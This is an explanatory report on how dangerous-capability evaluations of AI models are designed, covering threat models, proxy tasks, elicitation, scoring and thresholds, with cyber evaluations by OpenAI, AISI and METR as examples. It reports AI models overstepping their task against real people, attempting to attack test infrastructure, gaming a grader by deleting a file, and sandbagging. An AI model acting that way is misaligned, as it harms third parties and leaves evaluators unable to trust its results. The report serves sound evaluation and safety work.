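# Judgment in dangerous-capability evaluations: from threat model to tasks, thresholds and elicitation

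## What a dangerous-capability evaluation is and where judgment enters

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause severe harm by itself or help someone else cause it. The harms are mostly cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI agents acting outside human control. Letting a model attempt the harm itself would be unsafe, so evaluators give it related tasks and infer from the results what it could do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the aim as finding out whether a model is approaching, or has passed, a level of ability that "unlocks severe harm".

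Evaluators usually start by writing down how the harm could come about. They then pick tasks that stand in for it, try to get the model's best performance on them, and score the attempts. Someone compares the score with a threshold set beforehand and decides what follows, which may be nothing, more safeguards, or a delayed release. Judgment enters in choosing the tasks, in deciding whether the model has had enough help to perform at its best, and in setting the score that should lead to action.

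A 2026 evaluation by OpenAI is a convenient example because the company published most of the steps. OpenAI was preparing GPT-6 Astra, then called Astra, and wanted to know how good it was at breaking into computer systems.

### The threat model and the tasks

A threat model describes how harm could come about, including who or what causes it, the steps involved and the target. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two. In one, a malicious person uses an AI model to find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and attack them. In the other, nobody intends harm, but the AI model takes damaging actions that no one authorized.

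Threats from malicious users and threats from a model acting alone call for different measurements. For malicious users, evaluators often measure uplift, which is how much the model's help improves a person's success at a task. If 20% of novices finish a laboratory exercise with internet search alone and 35% finish it with the model as well, the uplift is 15 percentage points. For a model acting alone, evaluators measure how much it can finish unaided. They often express this as a time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. At that rate, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

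Evaluators next need proxy tasks, which they can test safely and whose results they take as a sign of the ability the threat model needs. OpenAI started with ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks (exploits). Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that the answers might have leaked into the training data, which made the score less informative. So it built a second set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on these than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before (zero-days). Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built a chain of exploits that ran commands on the host computer once someone opened a web page. In the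 operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control.

Each of these tasks is closer to the feared harm than the one before, but none required Astra to cause that harm, for example by shutting down a hospital. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) says that performance on a proxy task should correlate with the broader ability, but someone who knows the field has to estimate how well it does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a related difficulty in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Performance varied greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area was poor evidence about the others.

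### Drawing out what the model can do

A model often does better on a task when it has good tools and instructions. Elicitation is work done after training to draw out a model's best performance, by prompting, tools, scaffolding, more computation or fine-tuning. A small example is rewriting the instructions until the model stops misreading the task. Scaffolding is the program around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and act over many steps. A simple scaffold passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the output. Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of examples or rewards, such as a few hundred solved problems from the field under test.

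Refusals are also an obstacle, because evaluators can't tell whether a model that declines to write an exploit could have written one. They therefore prefer to test a helpful-only model, a version without the training or filters that make it refuse harmful requests. OpenAI reported Astra's results with the permissions of Daybreak Blue, its access program for defensive security work, instead of the default settings.

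Testers must judge when to stop trying to draw out a model's best performance, and the threat model should inform that judgment. A model is under-elicited when its test result is below what it could do with effort that a relevant actor could supply. If testers stop a model after an hour and a criminal group could easily run it for a week, the score may be too low for a threat model about that group, though adequate for one about a teenager acting out of boredom. AISI tries to scale its effort this way, using more specialized elicitation where it worries about motivated and well-funded attackers, but it admitted to "a long way to go" before it could claim to have come near what such an attacker would get out of a model. Time also limits elicitation. AISI's lightest tier of automated tests takes a few days and gives low confidence that the result is the model's best. The fullest tier, which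 includes experts probing the model by hand and sometimes trials with people, can take several weeks.

METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, calls a failed run a spurious failure if its cause is easy to fix and reveals nothing about the model's underlying ability. For example, an agent might write a correct program but save it under the wrong file name. In its guidelines, METR asks testers to look for such failures and correct them. It warns that testers can score a model too low by missing a fixable failure or too high by excusing a real one.

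Realistic elicitation also creates risks. AISI gave agents internet access in a cyber evaluation because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents went well beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests in response and resumed most of its evaluation work only around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

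### From score to decision

A capability threshold is a level of ability that a developer or government has said calls for further safeguards or decisions. Under OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, produce working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems. It also reaches that threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

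Neither condition specifies a test score, so someone has to decide whether a perfect ExploitBench result, 20 flaws in one browser engine and the experts' work on a browser and an operating system amount to "many" critical systems. OpenAI took several weeks to decide. On August 6 it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level, as *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the next day, and it paused internal work on Astra that lacked stricter security controls. On September 1 it declared the threshold met. By then it had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and it initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

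*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends settling thresholds while designing the evaluation rather than after the results come in. AISI also aims to say in advance which results would count as crossing a threshold. Settling this early helps because a developer with a finished model and a launch date is badly placed to decide what a word like "many" means.

### The two errors

An evaluation can make a model look weaker than it is or stronger than it is, and different people pay for the two mistakes.

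If evaluators underestimate a model, the developer may release it with safeguards that are too weak, and the harm falls largely on the people and organizations that the model helps someone attack. If they overestimate it, the developer faces delays and lost sales, and legitimate users are also worse off. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to slow or block some legitimate work, including defensive security, and if Astra's rating were too high, that disruption would be unnecessary. A developer that tests its own model therefore bears most of the harm from overestimating it but only part of the harm from underestimating it, which is a good reason to want outside testers.

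Both errors can be present in one test. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two models broke into it in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. That description has some merit, because the median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports, and any serious attacker could spend more, build better scaffolding or put a person in charge. But the same article lists faults that made the attack easier. A misconfigured router let the models reach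 protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones, AISI had turned off one of Windows' main protections for technical reasons, and no human defenders were watching. "Floor" therefore seems fair as a description of the effort that went into the attack, but less convincing as a description of how hard the target was.

### Why a failed test is weaker evidence

A developer may argue that a model is acceptably safe because it could not do the harm even without safeguards. This is called an inability argument. For example, a developer might argue that removing a model's refusals would not matter because the model cannot write a working exploit. *Safety Cases* (2024) breaks this argument into parts. A model that fails the proxy tasks must also be unable to carry out the harmful plan. The model must fail those tasks even after fine-tuning that reliably brings out what it can do. It must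 also stay incapable while people use and modify it after release. Showing that a model *is* dangerous is much easier, because the developer can have it do the tasks.

A model can fail a task for several reasons. It may lack the ability. The task may be broken, or it may test one route to the harm when another is open. *Declare and Justify* (2024) stresses that a proxy task gives little reassurance if the model could reach the dangerous result by a route the evaluators never thought of. The tester may have used poor tools, a clumsy prompt or too small a budget. The model may also be sandbagging, which means concealing its true ability in a test, either strategically or because someone trained it to. For example, a model is sandbagging if it works out the right answer to a chemistry question and then gives a wrong one to seem harmless.

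In an invented example, evaluators start out thinking a model is as likely as not to be capable of a task. A capable model passes their test 60% of the time, because elicitation is imperfect, and an incapable one passes 2% of the time, through a leaked answer or a grading mistake. A pass raises the probability that the model is capable from 50% to about 97%, while a failure lowers it only to about 29%. If better elicitation raised a capable model's pass rate to 95%, a failure would lower the probability to about 5%.

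Passes also need checking, because they can result from contamination or cheating. OpenAI built a test in which a model given very hard tasks could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of cases. A careless grader could score a successful shortcut as skill at the assigned problem. Even without contamination or cheating, a pass shows only that the model can do the proxy task.

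Sometimes one model's pass helps to interpret another's failure. The Astra models broke the Zero Energy network, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on it can't be explained by the network being unbreakable. Sol either lacks the ability or needed more help than it got.

### Who runs the tests

Developers run most of these evaluations themselves. They have the fullest access to the model, including its weights (the numbers that training produces), early copies, and versions that don't refuse requests, while outside evaluators have only the access that developers agree to give them. Developers also have the commercial stake described above.

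METR publishes tasks, elicitation guidelines and an example protocol for testing autonomous abilities. In the first version of these resources, it judged that much better elicitation was probably possible, especially for someone with access to a model's weights or more flexible fine-tuning.

AISI wants helpful-only models, the power to switch safeguards on and off, and fine-tuning access. But it depends on voluntary agreements with companies, most of them American, to get models before release. That access looked uncertain in 2026. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes reports in September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. In October the British minister for AI said that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini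 4 Argon. The Zero Energy tests show that AISI has since had at least some models with their safeguards off.

The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses the new name and gives it the job of making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations, chiefly of cyber, biological and chemical risks. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to testing before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Developers may supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital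 Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Tom's Hardware reported that the center had completed more than 40 assessments by the time of the May agreements. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the center has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research.

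### The position in late 2026

The disagreement about the strongest models is now over which capability level they have reached and how strongly the evidence supports that level, rather than whether they are harmless. OpenAI has treated models as "High" in cybersecurity since February 2026 and Astra as "Critical" since September. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, had Astra attack real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports that most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved and that neither model solved one from the top tier. After the Zero Energy test, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that it did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organization. But he thought it "perhaps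 likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

A developer can no longer argue that a model at this level is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's case for releasing Astra rests on its safeguards, which don't always work. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving disallowed cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

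## Turning a threat model into test tasks

Before evaluators can choose proxy tasks for a threat model such as "a criminal uses an AI model to break into a power company", they have to work out what the criminal would need from the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organizations don't take the earlier step of systematically listing the ways people could misuse their systems.

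*Safety case template for frontier AI* gives a template for an inability argument that covers every step from a feared cyberattack to a set of test tasks. A developer starts with the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then splits it into narrower claims until test results can support them. The developer also records how the reasoning could fail.

### From a feared attack to a set of tasks

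The template first separates familiar kinds of cyberattack from new kinds that AI might make possible. The test tasks cover only the familiar kinds, because nobody can list the new ones in advance. The developer watches for those after release instead.

For familiar attacks, the developer writes risk models, which are narrow threat models that each specify an actor, a method of causing harm and a target. In the template's worked example, the actor is a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, who knows little about security and has several weeks and up to $1,000. The method is finding and exploiting software flaws, and the target is critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water supply. The template defines uplift more strictly than most trials do. Help from the AI model counts only if it brings the analyst up to the level of a more skilled class of attacker, the lowest of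 which has one to three years of professional security experience.

Actors, methods and targets combine into more risk models than anyone could test. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) counts 560 combinations from standard lists. The template's solution is to test at least the "easiest" risk models, where the least sophisticated help would be enough to cause harm. The reasoning is that an AI model that can't provide even that help is unlikely to be dangerous in the others.

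This works better for people, whose skills tend to build on one another, than for AI models, whose skills are uneven. A model might explain things too poorly to help a data analyst but still spot a rare flaw that an expert had missed. AISI found that performance varied greatly between areas of cybersecurity, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously. A developer would do well to also test at least one risk model with an expert actor.

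The next step is to derive proxy tasks. The data analyst would have to find a flaw and then use it, so the template has one set of tasks for discovery and another for exploitation. Both sets consist of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must retrieve hidden text from a computer system. Software can grade these quickly because the player either finds the text or doesn't. A discovery task might involve identifying which file in a program contains a flaw. Each set has score levels that correspond to different kinds of attacker.

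The developer then has to argue that the tasks are adequate, meaning that a model that fails them is of no concern under that risk model. The developer can show either that the tasks resemble the steps of the real attack or that scores on them predict success at those steps, even if the tasks look different. The evidence can come from experts' judgment or from experiments in which people of known skill attempt the tasks. Low scores on the discovery tasks alone wouldn't be enough, because a model that fails all of them could still help an attacker who already knows of a flaw.

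The template also lists objections to its own method. Evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly on. This is hard to detect from the results, because an unsuitable set of tasks and an incapable model both produce low scores. A model with middling scores on discovery and exploitation could also be more useful in an attack than either score suggests, because the two abilities may combine. Governments keep some methods of attack secret, so a developer may not know that an important risk model is missing.

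The suggested remedies are outside review of the tasks, a shared standard for writing them, and cooperation with national cybersecurity agencies. Outside review seems the most important for preventing biased task selection, since a shared standard doesn't stop a developer from leaving out awkward tasks.

### Starting from the decision

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* starts one stage earlier, with the decision that the results will inform. Evaluators then choose threat models and specific scenarios, work out which abilities would make a critical difference to the attacker, and set thresholds for those abilities.

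In its running example, a decision maker must decide whether to allow a model's deployment. The worry is that software developers employed at critical infrastructure could use the model to attack it from inside. The decision maker is interested only in the next year and in one jurisdiction, so if that jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, no nuclear scenario is needed. The insiders can already program and know their employer's systems, so tests of general coding, or of researching the target from outside, would reveal little about the added danger. The insiders may lack the ability to move from a machine they can use to more important ones on the same network, so the example focuses on that ability.

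The target is much the same as in the template's example, but the tasks differ because the actor is different. A data analyst attacking from outside needs a way in, which an employee already has. A high score on a general cybersecurity benchmark could be alarming for one of these threat models and nearly irrelevant to the other.

Evaluators don't always work in this order. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* (Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen) describes how AISI developed its question sets and risk models together. Results from early questions led to more detailed risk models, which led to new questions. This is a sensible way to learn about an unfamiliar danger, but it is riskier when a model's release depends on the outcome, because people who revise tasks after seeing scores can drift towards the result they want.

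METR took a more general approach in the first version of its task suite, in 2024, and admitted that its tasks were "not that closely tied to particular threat models". The tasks measured something more like the ability to do professional-level engineering and research without help. The hardest would take an experienced person a week.

General tasks make sense when the worry is a model acting on its own. Such a model could cause harm by many routes, most of which would require it to plan, explore and recover from errors. If it can't do those things on ordinary software projects, evaluators have some reassurance about routes they never thought of. But a pass is hard to interpret, because a model that can complete a week-long engineering project may still be unable to copy itself to another company's servers and stay hidden there. General tasks therefore become less useful as models start to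 pass them. METR said it wanted tasks with clearer links to the steps in concrete threat models.

### Finding the bottleneck

Most attacks need several steps, and building good tests for all of them is expensive. An invented example shows how evaluators can choose which steps to test. Suppose a plan has three independent steps, which an attacker without AI completes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. The plan works only if every step does, so its probability of success is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04. The table shows what happens if a model raises one of the three probabilities by 0.4.

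| Help from the model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 4% |
| Step 1 only | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 7.2% |
| Step 2 only | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 12% |
| Step 3 only | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 8% |

Help with step 2 triples the attacker's chances, while the same amount of help with step 1 less than doubles them. The plan would work only 8% of the time if the model made step 1 certain to succeed, compared with 20% if it made step 2 certain. Evaluators who can build only one good task should usually build it for step 2, the bottleneck, because they might learn little about the danger from a high score on a step 1 task.

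But a low-probability step is worth testing only if a model can raise its probability substantially. If step 2 required getting into a locked building, a model might raise its probability only from 0.2 to 0.22, which would bring the plan's chance of success to 4.4%. A task for step 1 would then be more informative. The bottleneck can also move. Once a model has raised step 2's probability to 0.6, step 3 is the least likely to succeed, and evaluators may need a new task.

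Multiplying the three numbers is correct only if the steps are independent. Suppose half the attackers are skilled and half are novices. Skilled attackers complete the steps with probabilities of 0.8, 0.35 and 0.7, and novices with probabilities of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.1. The averages are still 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, but the plan succeeds almost 10% of the time instead of 4%, because attackers who complete one step tend to complete the others.

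The novices alone succeed 0.1% of the time. If a model raises their performance on any one step to the skilled level, they still succeed less than 1% of the time. If it raises their performance on all three, they succeed 19.6% of the time. An evaluator who considered each improvement separately would conclude that each one hardly mattered and miss their combined effect.

Dependence between steps can also work against the attacker. A clumsy first step might alert the defenders and make the second step harder. A test that starts the model at the second step, with nobody alerted, would then overstate what the model could do in a real attack. Evaluators need the probability that each step succeeds given how the earlier ones went, which is hard to estimate without running at least some tests of the whole sequence.

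Google DeepMind has used bottlenecks in cyberattacks to choose tests. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 12,000 recorded cases of AI use in cyber incidents and chose seven typical kinds of attack. They then used incident data and experts' estimates of the resources required to find the phases that held attackers back. According to Murray and colleagues, a phase counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's estimated resources. Rodriguez and colleagues wanted tests that measure how much a model reduces the resources those phases require, such as time or expertise.

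They concluded that existing evaluations covered exploiting flaws heavily but often left out researching the target, avoiding detection and keeping access. This is useful because a developer could otherwise keep adding exploitation tasks and believe its tests were becoming more complete. The method's weakness is that past incidents mostly show where human attackers struggled. A model may find different steps difficult, or take a route that no human attacker would have had the patience for.

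### From task scores to estimated harm

A developer who knows which step to test still doesn't know how much harm a high score implies. SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, has tried to estimate this. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes an early pilot in which experts used information from Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, to estimate probabilities. For example, an expert who learned that a model could solve a certain challenge might raise their estimate of the chance of success at a malware-writing step by 5%.

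SaferAI's full method combines the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. In another invented example, suppose 50 groups each make two attempts a year, 4% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $4 million a year. If a model raises the success rate to 12%, the expected damage rises to $12 million. If the model also saves so much time that each group makes four attempts, it rises to $24 million. A test of the bottleneck step would measure only the change in the success rate.

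*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. It considered about two dozen cyber benchmarks but used only Cybench and BountyBench, which has 40 real flaws from programs that pay people to report them. Many of the others were multiple-choice or graded by AI models. Neither chosen benchmark tests deception, which some of the nine attacks require. For the steps that involve deceiving people, the experts had to guess from a model's technical skill how persuasive it would be.

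The results suggested that AI systems available at the time increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. But the researchers advised against using the exact figures for decisions, and the disagreement among their experts supports that advice. The nine experts who gave estimates for one scenario differed much more about the numbers of attackers and attempts and the amount of damage than about probabilities. Their estimates of AI's effect also varied more as the benchmark tasks got harder. The estimates are therefore least reliable for highly capable models, where developers need them most.

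Murray and colleagues also tested their review process by altering three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three. This suggests that reviewers can catch large errors, but the test involved only one expert, and it doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right.

Another difficulty is that the parts of the estimate are not independent. For example, more people may attempt an attack if they think it is likely to work, which SaferAI's calculations leave out. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends wider use of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of events whose probabilities depend on one another. An analyst can use one to show how an attacker's skill affects several steps, and update it as evidence comes in. SaferAI already uses a simplified version. A fuller network would require estimating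 many more variables.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* avoids a numerical limit on risk, on the grounds that connecting test results to one would suggest more rigor than evaluators can achieve. SaferAI's researchers argue that a specific forecast, such as a tenfold rise in damage, is easier to check than a vague one. Both points seem right. Numbers this uncertain are a poor basis for releasing a model, but they help evaluators choose tasks by showing which steps no benchmark covers and where experts disagree most.

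### Choices in building the tasks

After choosing which ability to test, evaluators have to decide how realistic the task should be. Realistic tasks are usually more informative, but they cost more and can be dangerous. For example, real attackers have internet access, so a model tested without it may seem weaker than it would be in their hands. But a model with internet access can look up a published flaw, and a task meant to measure discovery then measures the use of known solutions. The model can also reach real systems, as AISI's agents did when they acted against real people. One possible compromise is a frozen, offline copy of the reference material an attacker would consult. The copy would leave some things out, but for a task about finding new flaws, keeping the answer out of reach is more important.

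The realism of a written question depends on who is supposed to be asking it. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen often saw questions that were too "exam-like". A real novice's question might include a common misconception, and an expert's might draw on several fields.

A task can also look relevant without measuring the intended ability. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* points out that several groups have tested models on challenges from a well-known cybersecurity competition, but some of the challenges require only general computer science, such as finding a way through a maze. Difficulty ratings can mislead too. Evaluators sometimes rate a challenge by how long the fastest human team took, but some challenges take a long time only because a computer has to try a huge number of possibilities.

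Evaluators must also choose between testing parts of an attack and testing all of it. If they score only complete success, a model that gets 90% of the way and then fails receives zero. That may be appropriate when the concern is a model acting alone, but it is misleading when the concern is a person using a model, because the person might be able to complete the attack. Cybench lets evaluators score a model either on the whole challenge or on its average success across smaller sub-tasks.

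Testing the parts of an attack separately is cheaper and shows where the model gets stuck, but it can miss effects between steps, as in the example of the novices. It also means deciding in advance how the attack will go, so a model that would have taken another route gets no credit. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* recommends mixing tests of narrow abilities with tests of whole operations in most cases, with some overlap between tasks so that one lucky or unlucky result matters less. With a limited budget, a few whole operations with checkpoints, plus a larger number of tasks on the bottleneck, seems a reasonable mix.

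Grading involves a similar choice between cost and depth. AISI's question sets ask for open-ended answers of roughly 100 to 400 words. Having experts grade them all would be too slow and expensive, so an AI model grades them using guidance that experts have written. When AISI tests a new system, experts usually grade 50 of its answers to each question set as a check. AISI measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Its finished question sets typically score between 0.75 and 0.90. Experts also make mistakes, and disagreement among them may mean that the guidance is unclear.

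Automatic grading works well when the outcome is easy to check, but it often misses how the model reached that outcome. In one capture-the-flag challenge, a model wrote out a command and its correct output before running anything. It passed, but it had evidently seen the challenge in training. In a debugging task, a model's score depended on matching the contents of a file. The model deleted the file, submitted an empty answer and got a nearly perfect score. A person reading the record of either attempt would probably have noticed the problem, so evaluators should have experts read at least a sample of the passing attempts.

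Finally, evaluators have to decide how much to publish. Secrecy keeps answers out of future training data, which is why Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 unpublished challenges written by an outside company. But it also makes it harder to catch a developer that picked tasks its model would fail. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) says that how evaluators carry out assessments is often opaque. Inviting outside evaluators doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

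Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that researchers studying uplift register their plans confidentially with a government AI institute, and that independent reviewers examine the methods before anyone collects data. The same arrangement could work for other capability tests. It would keep the answers private while making it harder for a developer to swap tasks after seeing the scores.

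### Whether the tasks predict the harm

Evaluators can give good written reasons to think a task resembles a step in an attack, but they can't establish by argument alone that success at the task predicts success in the attack. Testing that would require carrying out the attack, which nobody does. A safe task often leaves out things that make a real attack difficult, such as defenders who fight back, and things that make it easier, such as the chance to try again on another target.

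Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to test part of the connection between a proxy and the harmful task it stands for. Researchers would rate tasks on several dimensions, calculate how similar they are, and check whether scores on a proxy predict scores on similar tasks. They suggest requiring an R² above 0.25 on data not used to fit the prediction, which roughly means that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in results. That would be better than relying on experts' impressions, but it is a low bar, since most of the variation could still come from something else. The check also compares only safe tasks, so applying the result to a harmful one would require assuming that nothing important changes when the task becomes dangerous.

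This uncertainty is especially a problem for a developer that wants to treat a model's failure on tests as reassurance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that established evaluation methods can't give high-confidence assurances about a model's worst-case risks, and that most evaluations tend to underestimate them. Trials with people can check whether a model that does well on proxy tasks also gives people practical help. Records of real attacks would be more direct evidence, but Murray and colleagues found that reports of incidents involving AI were too scarce for reliable statistics and don't necessarily show how newer models will behave.

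## Choosing the threshold a score is compared with

Someone has to decide what score on the proxy tasks is too high. METR's 2024 example protocol for testing whether an AI agent could cause a catastrophe on its own lists three things a developer needs to settle before setting this threshold: how much risk is tolerable, how likely a model with a given score is to cause a catastrophe, and how far to adjust the score for later improvements.

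### Risk, likelihood and adjustment

METR illustrated the first input with a developer that keeps its chance of causing a catastrophe below 1% over its whole existence. That might require keeping the risk from the next few increases in scale below 0.1%, since ten decisions at 0.1% each would add up to almost 1%. METR didn't recommend these figures, and pointed out that most industries tolerate far less risk. Testing can't determine this number because it depends on how much danger it is acceptable to impose on other people, and METR thought the public should have a say in it.

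The second input is the hardest to estimate, because there are no past AI catastrophes to count. METR's example was an unfinished study of what an AI system would need to acquire, pay for and maintain its own computer chips. In 2024 METR had no general rule it felt able to defend for turning scores into required precautions.

The third input leads to a safety margin, which is the gap between the level the developer thinks is dangerous and the highest test score it will accept. Suppose a developer accepts a 0.1% risk from any one decision, and its experts think a model that scores eight hours carries about that much. If users' better scaffolding could double the score after release, the developer should release only models that score below four hours. If it also wants to train a successor and expects the extra computation to double the score again, the limit for training is two hours. The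 developer could then release a model that scores three hours, but should not scale it up.

The margin should be largest when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then fine-tune the model and the developer can't take it back. METR released a short research report to help developers choose a margin for improvements made after training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". OpenAI says it accounts for this, but its rules for measuring capabilities don't set the size of the margin, so an outsider can't check whether it included one.

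### Turning many results into one score

METR's protocol combines results from many tasks into a single number of hours. It groups tasks into levels by how long they take a skilled person, and each level covers tasks about four times as long as those in the level before. The table shows one of METR's examples.

| Level | Task length | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–4 minutes | 1 |
| 1 | 4–15 minutes | 0.94 |
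| 2 | 15–60 minutes | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1–4 hours | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4–16 hours | 0.1 |
| 5 | 16–64 hours | 0 |
| 6 | 64–256 hours | 0 |

The evaluator adds up the success rates to get L, which here is 1 + 0.94 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 3.34. The score in hours is H = 4^L / 60, so this model scores 4^3.34 / 60, or about 1.7 hours.

A simpler case shows why the formula works. A model that passed every task in the first three levels and none above them would have L = 3 and a score of 4^3 = 64 minutes, roughly where the third level ends. A real model fails some tasks below its score and passes some above it, and the score is the point where these failures and successes balance. Raising the success rate in any one level by 0.1 raises the score by about 15%.

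Each level counts equally however many tasks it contains, so evaluators can improve the tests by adding tasks to a level without systematically shifting the scores, and can keep the old thresholds. But METR had only one or two tasks in each of the top two levels, and passing the only task in a level would quadruple a model's score.

The single number can also hide an odd pattern of results. In another of METR's examples, a model passes only 70% of tasks that take several minutes but still passes 20% of those that take up to 256 hours. The formula gives the model a score of 2.8 hours. METR advises evaluators to treat that score as misleading and look for the cause.

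This score differs from METR's later 50% time horizon. The two can have similar values when success falls steadily as tasks get longer, but a threshold set for one shouldn't be applied to the other.

METR averaged success over repeated runs instead of checking whether a model ever succeeds, because an AI system trying to gather resources and resist shutdown would need to do many routine things reliably. A model with 90% reliability would complete 24 such tasks in a row only about 8% of the time. For other threats, one success is enough. An attacker who can make 20 independent attempts with a 10% chance each will succeed at least once 88% of the time, so a threshold based only on the average would be too lenient.

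METR offered one threshold, a score of one hour, which it called "very conservative". If a model scored below that, METR thought it unlikely that keeping the model, using it, releasing it or scaling it up fourfold would carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. Frontier models have since scored far above one hour, so the threshold can't be used to show that their risk is low. Exceeding it doesn't show that they are dangerous either, because METR gave no estimate of the risk above one hour.

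### Compared with whom, and with what

When the threat is a person using a model, both the tasks and the threshold depend on who that person is. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry concerns "novice" actors, meaning anyone with basic relevant technical training. Its Critical threshold includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. A model that troubleshoots laboratory problems as well as an average expert could give a novice advice they would otherwise lack, but it might add little to what an expert already knows.

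The threshold also needs a baseline for what a person could do without the model. For biology and chemistry, OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021. Suppose 5% of novices complete an exercise with those tools, 14% with a developer's previous model and 20% with its new one. The new model's uplift is 15 percentage points against the 2021 baseline but 6 against the previous model. If the baseline were reset to the previous model at each release, a series of small improvements could make novices competent without any one model crossing a threshold of 10 points.

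A fixed baseline gets harder to reproduce, though, because today's trial participants have probably used AI for years. It also doesn't measure how much danger a release adds when similar models are already available. OpenAI deals with that separately. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that it announces the change, keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk. This is more sensible than moving the baseline, because OpenAI's model keeps its rating and the public can see what changed.

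### Scores close to the line

A measured score depends partly on luck. METR found that an agent's performance on the same task could vary greatly between runs. Evaluators therefore calculate a confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the result. If a model passes 6 of 20 tasks, its measured success rate is 30%, but the 95% interval runs from about 12% to 54%. A developer with a threshold of 50% can't conclude that the model is below it.

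METR's rule is to repeat all the tasks until the whole interval lies below the threshold, or else treat the model as above it. Evaluators also have to correct for stopping early, because checking after every round and stopping at the first good result clears too many models.

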